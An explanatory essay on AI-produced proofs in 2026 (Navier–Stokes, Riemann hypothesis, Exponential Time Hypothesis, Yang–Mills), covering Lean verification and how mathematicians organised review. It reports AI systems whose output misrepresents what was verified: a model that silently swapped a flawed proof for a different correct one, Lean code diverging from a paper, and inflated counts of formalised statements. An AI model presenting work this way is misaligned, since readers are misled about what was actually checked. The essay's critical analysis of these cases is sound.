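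5. Lean can list the axioms, which are the statements the proof relies on without proving them. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An author who is stuck can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the list will then show an extra axiom.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who found it or how. An AI can guess thousands of times, and only a guess that follows the rules will pass. This partly answers Tymoczko. The Martians had to trust Simon, but someone who runs Lean on an AI's proof has to trust the kernel rather than the AI. The kernel is a much smaller program and works in a completely different way.

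That program could still be faulty, so Tymoczko was right that some of the evidence is about machines. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The usual precaution is to export the finished proof and check it with other kernels. Because different people wrote these kernels in different programming languages, they are unlikely to contain the same bug.

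### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if a definition is wrong. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, such as 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose an AI leaves out "other than itself" and defines a perfect number as one that equals the sum of all its divisors. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 now counts as perfect, and it is odd. The AI can therefore prove in one line that an odd perfect number exists. Every kernel will accept the proof, because each step is valid and it uses only the standard axioms.

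A person could catch this mistake in seconds by trying the definition on 6, whose divisors add up to 12. Other mistakes are harder to see. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point to a standard Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. When the set is empty, the function returns 0 instead of an error. In their example, a textbook refers to the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number is itself plus 0, but Lean sets it to 0 and accepts a proof about it.

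People have published formal proofs that don't prove what they are said to prove. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a complete Lean proof of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, verified without any "sorry", Lean's marker for an unproved step. Five minutes later, another user replied by quoting a line of the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

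Meta made similar mistakes on a far larger scale. In spring 2026 it announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mostly by asking other AI systems.

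### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must always stay smooth or can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can break down. About 10,000 AI agents produced a 166-page paper in 88 hours, and NPR estimated the computing cost at $6–10 million. On 8 September OpenAI described the result to reporters before it had published the proof. Stan (2026) pointed this out that evening in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the mathematicians in a dispute with OpenAI over credit, had already posted Lean code for their own results on related equations.

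OpenAI then released Lean code too, and it compiled, which means Lean accepted every step. The translation into Lean had taken 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared this with an old rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise a page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and Cook was comparing one person's working hours with the running time of a large computer system. But even if his estimate is 10 times too high, formal checking has gone from a project lasting years to something a company can do in less than a day.

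Mathematicians accepted the theorem, but they found the paper hard to learn from. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the paper does not show which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas connect. Buckmaster, a rival, called it "a terribly written paper", though he admitted that his own rushed preprints were not very well written either.

On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code does not confirm the paper line by line. One of the paper's estimates bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5, so it is weaker. A second estimate, of the fluid's pressure, has a different formula and a different argument in the Lean code. The paper bounds the pressure term using one measure of the flow's size, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how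 sharply the flow changes from place to place.

Neither mismatch shows an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming one. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study at Cambridge, thinks the code accurately reflects a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

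That is quite plausible, given how AI systems produce formal proofs. The system writes Lean code using the written argument as a guide, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with GPT-6 Astra and a simple cubic, *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. They gave the model a proof that the cubic is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for that proof in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the cubic as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who checked only whether the code compiled would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

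If OpenAI did produce two proofs, only the Lean proof has passed a check. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether fluids can break down in this way, but it matters a good deal to mathematicians trying to learn from the paper, because they are reading the unchecked proof. Anyone who reuses the sharper estimate in another problem cannot cite the Lean code to support it. If a step in the paper is wrong, people could spend months learning a technique that does not work.

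Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether an expression refers to anything can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a translator that never fails, but not a careful comparison of one paper with one body of code. Similarly, people and machines still prove theorems even though no program can settle every mathematical question. OpenAI could have compared its paper with its code before it published, or at least said that it had not. Kevin Buzzard made a similar complaint at the Royal Society in October, when he told mathematicians that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

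### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points have a real part of ½. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. For decades, mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, so Alpöge's proposal reached a familiar answer through reasoning that nobody could yet follow.

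The next day, the developers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. In their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, they declare "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They applied four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. The post appeared on 12 November, eight days before the proof was made public.

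| Criterion | What the Lean and Mathlib communities did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had reviewed |
| The code compiles | Collected reports from dozens of people who had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem, using two independent tools |
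| The proof is valid | Ran the exported proof through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers |

The first and third criteria address wrong definitions. Loeffler and Stoll had published the work behind Mathlib's statement in a journal the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the definition that the proof had to satisfy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). If the formal definition had been subtly wrong, those derivations would probably have failed.

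For the fourth criterion, Sutherland's published log covers all 175,187 files. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. A third, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

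Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, which nearly all mathematicians assume. The checkers worked on an exported file that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Some checks were unfinished when the communities issued their statement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November Sutherland was still running the complete export through Lean's standard kernel, along with an end-to-end check. The checks finished by then had found no errors.

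Lean's developers have an interest in showing that Lean works, and they were certifying the most famous proof it had ever handled. But nobody has to rely on their opinion, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the proof could also be wrong if the definition contained a mistake, because all of those programs would share it. The definition is at least short enough for people to read.

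James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99% while people were still checking the code, according to the press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. That speed is remarkable compared with the Kepler conjecture, where 12 referees needed years to become 99% certain. Maynard also warned about "making sure that a Lean verification is proving the thing that you want".

The certification did not convince everyone. On the day of the announcement, a woman who described herself as a physics graduate student claimed online that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. Singal (2026) found that several accounts with more than 150,000 followers reposted her claim, and that Gary Marcus, a well-known academic critic of AI, helped amplify it. On 23 November, two days after the certification, she was still insisting that the code did not prove the hypothesis. The University of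 Kansas told Singal that she had left its physics doctoral programme in 2017. He also found that experts still regarded the proof as correct.

Her credentials would not matter if she had found a real flaw. But a real flaw has to be in a specific place, such as a definition, an added axiom, a mismatch between two statements or a bug that several kernels share. People had already looked in each of those places, and anyone can look again. Few of the people who shared her claim or the certification could have judged 17 million lines of code, so both groups relied on somebody else's report. The certification, unlike her claim, came with instructions for repeating the check.

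The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided what to do and its rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

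### What people can build on a proof they do not understand

Some mathematicians could use the Riemann result immediately. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia notes that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed what the hypothesis would imply about the standard estimate of how many primes there are below *x*. If it is true, the estimate is wrong by less than

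√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

for every *x* above 2,657. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is within about 18 billion of the exact number, an error of less than one part in 100 million. To use this bound, nobody has to know why the hypothesis is true.

Alpöge and Claude also proved a version of the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. This guarantees that Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. The practical gain is small, because another fast test was proved correct in 2002 without assuming the hypothesis. Mathematicians were already so confident in the hypothesis that for years they had been doing much of what simply knowing it is true makes possible.

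An opaque proof is of limited use to someone who needs a slightly different theorem. The fraction 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats after six digits, the longest possible cycle for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for a family of functions outside the Dirichlet family. The certified proof does not cover that family. To extend it, somebody has to know which steps depend on special features of Dirichlet L-functions and what could replace them. Alpöge expects an extension to follow with more time, but checking the existing proof in Lean does not show whether he is right.

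Many mathematicians wanted a proof of the hypothesis mainly for such extensions. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said people value the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields.

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a verified proof of the hypothesis that nobody could understand. Head Topics summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison would not count a Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University does mathematics to understand, so he would immediately ask how the AI had done it. De Moura thought that such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could study it one part at a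 time. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expected AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished two reasons people may fail to understand a proof. Its author may have explained it badly, or it may be so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. If the explanation is bad, many mathematicians will work on improving it, with help from AI, and will probably succeed. If the proof can't be made simpler, they become more confident in something they already believed, but their work changes little.

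The length of the Riemann proof does not show whether people will be able to understand it. Specialists have understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, but Claude's formalisation of the theorem earlier this year ran to 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Much of a formal proof's length comes from spelling out steps and background that a paper would cover in a sentence or a citation. The Riemann proof's 17 million lines could therefore contain an argument that experts will one day teach in a graduate course, or one that nobody will ever be able to simplify.

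People already seem able to understand at least some of the proof. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves an analogue of the hypothesis in a setting where one can differentiate, an operation with no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Claude imitated this missing step with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, and within two days Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation.

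But Alpöge also wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint (2026) reports. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

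Conrad was comparing Claude's proof with a different one by his former student Alessandro Masullo, who had spent almost 12 years on it without using AI. Masullo's draft, which runs to more than 900 pages, became public on the same day. Conrad thought it was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Mathematicians can read Masullo's argument, learn from it and ask him questions about it, but they may need years to decide whether it is correct. They know Claude's proof is correct, but learning from it will take them a long time. If both proofs hold up, Masullo's could still be more useful, even though it is no longer needed to show that the hypothesis is true.

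The Week quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the AI's proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison is fair for people who care most about how a proof is found. But a number theorist whose paper begins "assume the Riemann hypothesis" only needed a proof of it.

When people only need the result, a check can therefore replace understanding of the proof, but not of the statement. This hardly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been studying the statement since 1859 and had agreed on a formal version before the proof appeared. But an AI can also prove theorems about objects it has defined itself. Nobody will have tested those definitions on familiar cases or used them in other work, and until somebody does, people learn very little about what the AI has proved from the fact that the code compiles.

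## How mathematicians and physicists organised the review of AI results in 2026

Before anyone can test an AI's definitions, somebody has to decide who sees the proof, when, and who gets credit for its ideas. Authors and journals normally make these decisions over months or years. In September 2026 OpenAI began announcing major results within days of obtaining them, so mathematicians and physicists had to improvise. By the end of November they had set up an advisory group for AI companies, a volunteer review of a result in computer science, and a committee that had kept most of a physics proof secret for a month.

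### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements, A to D, as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Statements A and B are that a flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

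The dispute over credit concerns that outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year trying to use smooth forces to make fluids break down, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. They credit the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had used rougher forces on related equations. By mid-August Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They hurriedly released it hours before OpenAI's announcement.

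Both sides agree that OpenAI started work after hearing about somebody else's progress. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the effort began on 1 September after a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge and Buckmaster. The rumour was that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and OpenAI set its new model to work on the remaining ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The two sides disagree about what other information OpenAI had. The Straits Times reports that Buckmaster accused the company of copying the pair's unusual approach, and that OpenAI denied any access to their work.

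Buckmaster's written statement is more cautious than that report suggests. He wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data and was not accusing anyone. He mainly argued that almost nobody else was pursuing smooth forces, and that a model given only the problem would be unlikely to choose that route within days. This is a good reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem lists the forced version as one of the ways to solve it and a company running 10,000 agents can try them all.

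He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into Codex, the company's coding tool. By his account, OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but they did not say whether it had been trained on the drafts. The difference matters because a model could absorb an idea in training without anyone at the company opening a user's files. As with the Copenhagen group's complaint about Anthropic, only the company has the records that could answer the question.

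Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, who works for a competitor, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied that it had taken up the problem after learning of the pair's method. The company also said it did not intend to claim the prize.

In *A Modest Proposal*, published the day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) suggested a rule that might prevent such disputes. He thought mathematicians who use AI agents should publish which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when, just as experimental scientists have to describe their equipment and procedure. Some of his readers objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document how they arrived at an idea, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to confirm than most research. Woit replied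 that he wanted mathematicians to know what the new tools could do and how to use them, and was not asking for reproducibility.

The rule would help with only part of Buckmaster's complaint. Dated prompts would show when OpenAI turned to smooth forces and whether a person had suggested them, but only the training records could show whether the model had already learned something from his drafts.

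### The Fields medallists' statement and the advisory group

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They objected to the race between companies and to how the companies presented their results. Mint quotes them as saying that solutions often came out "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup", which made it hard to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". Students learn by working on open problems, so a field that loses them may also lose its means of training people. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this fear is reasonable.

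The medallists wrote the statement in about a week. According to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, Tao regretted that there had been no time for a longer consultation but thought the situation too urgent to wait. In June a working group had already issued the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Neither the statement nor the declaration made anyone responsible for dealing with a company that had just solved a famous problem.

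Ten days after the statement, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced a body that might do so. OpenAI said its new model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the company was discussing how best to tell mathematicians. It had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group and invited others to join. The nine members of the group, AGMAI, include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They take no payment, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal and technical support.

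The group may give OpenAI unsolicited advice, but it will not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. This is a large gap, because the medallists had complained that companies were solving problems too fast for mathematicians to absorb the results, and a group that advises only on how to release results can do little about the speed.

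In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged the group's other weaknesses. He wrote that nine people could not represent the profession, that companies were free to ignore them and that it would be naïve to expect companies not to use their words for publicity. He joined partly because mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about what companies did next. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had by then endorsed the medallists' statement, which called on companies to address these problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to a company. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired academics, and that mathematicians should concentrate on organising themselves.

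AGMAI published its first recommendations on 29 September 2026, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It then gives advice for companies that continue to do so, based on the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

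OpenAI carried on, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results, along with procedures for revising and citing them. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, condemned the release the next day. AHM (2026) called publishing so many files at once "a demonstration of power" and wrote that it showed "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* puts the association's membership at 752, so it speaks for far fewer people than signed the medallists' statement.

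The association's charge is too sweeping, because the advisory group had also explained what to do with existing results, and OpenAI says it consulted the group about that. But OpenAI clearly did not follow the group's first request. One of OpenAI's internal models produced another major result on 16 October, 17 days after the group had asked companies to stop.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

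That result concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. It starts with a list of variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". At least one of the three options in each condition must hold. The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition.

With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, but the best methods known before 2026 need only about 500 billion steps, or roughly 1.31ⁿ for *n* variables. Every ten extra variables still multiply the work by about 15. Over the years researchers had lowered the base from 2 to 1.31, and they could reasonably ask how much further it would fall.

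In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis: there is some number *c*, greater than 1, such that no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables in fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps. The hypothesis would hold even if *c* were only 1.0001, so refuting it means showing that for every *c* greater than 1, some method takes fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps. It is much weaker than the claim that one has to try almost every combination, which is how some news reports, including The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, describe it.

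As an invented example, a method that needed 2^√*n* steps would be a refutation. It would take about 1,000 steps for 100 variables, while a method needing 1.01ⁿ steps would take only about three. At 10,000 variables, the first would need about 10³⁰ steps and the second about 10⁴³. The first method's advantage keeps growing as puzzles get larger, but both are already impractical at that size. A refutation therefore need not give anyone a faster program.

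Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis because researchers use it to prove that other problems are hard. Suppose someone finds a way to rewrite any 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables as a timetabling problem with 5*n* classes. A fast enough timetabling program would then solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. So if the hypothesis is true, no such program exists, and researchers can stop looking for one. They have used such arguments for problems about networks, databases and computational biology.

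If the hypothesis is false, the rewriting still works, but the conclusion no longer follows. Nobody has shown that a fast timetabling program exists either, so the question is open again. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays a WIRED report.

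### Two refutations and an open review

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had found a method for counting the solutions of such puzzles in fewer than *c*ⁿ steps for every *c* greater than 1, once the puzzles are large enough. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. The method also works when each condition has more than three options, as long as the number is fixed. It is too slow to settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

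Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had the proof on 16 October and a Lean version the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the Lean version confirms a slightly slower running time than the paper claims. The slower time is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but researchers who want to use the faster one have to rely on the written argument, as do those who reuse the sharper estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper.

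Anthropic also claimed a refutation and, like OpenAI, published it both in ordinary language and in Lean. Lean already checks the individual steps of the proof, so a second refutation adds little confidence in those, but it could add a good deal of confidence in the definitions. Stating the hypothesis formally requires defining what counts as one step of a computation, and a careless definition might allow a gigantic calculation as a single step. If the two companies wrote their definitions separately, they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

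Impagliazzo and Paturi, both of the University of California, San Diego, agreed to lead an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. OpenAI had involved them before the announcement, but they said their participation did not certify that the result was correct. They also asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference on the result. The reviewers are unpaid and may publish whatever they conclude, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

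Of the three reviewers, Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised but did not expect the research built on the hypothesis to disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and he worried that people might be left with little to do except check machine discoveries.

This mixture is useful in a review. Two of the reviewers proposed the idea that the AI claims to have refuted, so they have a strong reason to look for a flaw, while Williams is not attached to the idea. The refutation also seemed much less strange to Williams than to most of his colleagues, so he is unlikely to dismiss it for being unconventional.

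When WIRED reported on the two proofs, independent researchers had not yet verified either. The review group is not known to have published a verdict since. The refutation has strong support from Lean, but people still need to confirm that the formal statements match the hypothesis and work out what the proofs mean for papers that relied on the hypothesis.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI announced two other results on 26 October and handled each differently. It simply published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves that implies the Kakeya conjecture on rotating needles. But it gave a 1,147-page physics proof to a committee of five physicists, who decided not to release it yet. OpenAI said of its methods, "We do not yet know which of these three approaches will be most useful".

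Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Their calculations agree very well with experiments, but they rely on approximations, and nobody had proved that an exact theory exists. The Clay Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it does and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence but not the mass gap. It also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the theory, and "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles.

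David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, chaired the committee. Its other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who had argued with Thurston about rigour in the 1990s. They wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. On 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones, and the code with the written argument. They hoped to publish the code for pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without quarks, the following week.

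They released that code later in November with an assessment. On 25 November they released everything else and defended the delay. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission then passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

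A formal theorem can be too weak without containing any error. Physicists have long known of simple quantum theories that meet the usual general requirements for a quantum theory but in which particles pass through one another without interacting. If a formal statement specified only those requirements, one of these theories would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Yang–Mills. The weakness the committee found was evidently less serious, since the construction also passed the stronger tests.

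Douglas and colleagues saw these faults as a reason for a short, fixed delay, so that people receive such a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. They compared this to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days. But they accepted that the group applying a delay policy should not set it. They wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and promised not to delay any further releases until that had happened. They marked each item released on 25 November as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

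### Woit's objections

Woit thought that the committee had helped OpenAI make misleading claims. His most technical objection concerns the word "exists". Physicists can approximate Yang–Mills theory on finer and finer grids of points. One way to argue that an exact theory exists is to show that some of these approximations must approach a limit, without finding out what the limit is like. Similarly, a mathematician can prove that some of the numbers in any infinite list between 0 and 1 must cluster around at least one value, without knowing that value. But the argument does not show that the value is greater than 0.

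The official description of the Clay problem explicitly rules out this kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit concluded that OpenAI had not solved half of the problem, although its announcement implied that it had. The committee's findings do not contradict him, because it tested whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, and a result could pass those tests without meeting the conditions for the prize. Jaffe wrote the official description with Witten, so he was well placed to judge both questions, but the committee's statement of 25 November addresses only whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory.

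Once the rest of the material was public, Woit also challenged the claim about the Standard Model. The theory OpenAI had constructed has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, so in his view it could not be a completion of that model. For a month, nobody outside the committee and OpenAI could check this.

The strongest argument against the delay is that the company had already announced its conclusions, so the committee was holding back only the evidence. By contrast, as one of Woit's readers pointed out, arXiv's moderators do not publicise a paper while they hold it. The delay did not stop the unchecked claim from reaching people unable to judge it, and it kept the proof from researchers who could have checked it.

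Woit also dismissed the 1,147 pages as worthless after a quick look. That judgement deserves less weight than his specific objections, although he gave a reason for it. He argued that when an AI proves a new and important theorem in Lean, mathematicians know the paper contains something of value and may think it worth the effort to find it. A long physics manuscript offers no such guarantee if its formal theorem does not capture the physical claim. In effect, he judged that checking such a manuscript would take a lot of work and was unlikely to turn up anything of value. The committee's tests are some evidence that he underestimated the chance of finding something valuable in the work on pure Yang–Mills theory, but the committee had not finished assessing the more ambitious claims.

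He also worried about who sees such material first. In *Getting Access*, he reported hearing that a small group of American theorists was arranging preferred access to AI companies' models and computing power. This is second-hand and so weak evidence, but AGMAI had raised the same general concern. According to Enter.co, AGMAI advised companies on 25 October, a day before OpenAI's announcement, not to choose reviewers in advance because this gives some researchers access before others. Following that advice would have meant giving the Yang–Mills proof to everyone at once.

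### What each arrangement caught and missed

OpenAI used different arrangements for different results, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment. It still shows some clear differences.

| | Navier–Stokes | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yang–Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | Nobody; outsiders volunteered | OpenAI involved three experts, who lead the review | OpenAI approached the committee |
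| Independence | No ties to OpenAI needed | Unpaid and free to publish; OpenAI funds a conference | Unpaid and free to publish; sole control of the proof outside OpenAI |
| Speed | Paper and code public within about a day | Paper and code public at once; no known verdict | Last material public after 30 days, much of it unassessed |
| Openness | Proof public, training records private | Proof public, raw data promised | Proof secret at first, then public |
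| Credit | Disputed, with nobody to investigate | No comparable dispute reported | Committee found missing credit |

Open release worked well for the Navier–Stokes proof. Within four weeks, a volunteer team found that the paper and the Lean code did not match. But this depended on a few people choosing to do slow, unglamorous work on a very famous result. At four weeks each, one team would need about 28 years to check the 372 groups of results that OpenAI published on 6 October. Most of those results are less famous, so fewer people will volunteer to check them.

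The Yang–Mills committee found a similar fault before most people had seen the proof, and checked the credit given to earlier work. Outsiders might have found the same problems if OpenAI had published everything on 26 October. According to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct the written argument within hours of the Lean code's release. The committee could add the judgement of people who knew exactly what the theorem ought to say, but it could have done this while the proof was public, as the reviewers of the Exponential Time Hypothesis plan to do.

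If reviewers want a quiet period, the company has to stay quiet as well. OpenAI could have waited for the committee's assessment before announcing anything, so that nobody heard a claim they could not check. Competition makes waiting difficult. Anthropic had its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a company that waited a month could easily lose the credit for being first. Buckmaster and Alpöge felt the same pressure when they released papers they thought were badly written. Companies would accept a delay much more readily if they could record the date of a result with a neutral body and announce the result later.

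None of these arrangements could settle Buckmaster's original question. A committee can compare a proof with the published literature and notice a missing citation, but it cannot find out what a model learned in training unless the company opens its records. Unpaid reviewers are also not fully independent if the company decides who sees the next result, because those who hope for early access have a reason to avoid offending it.

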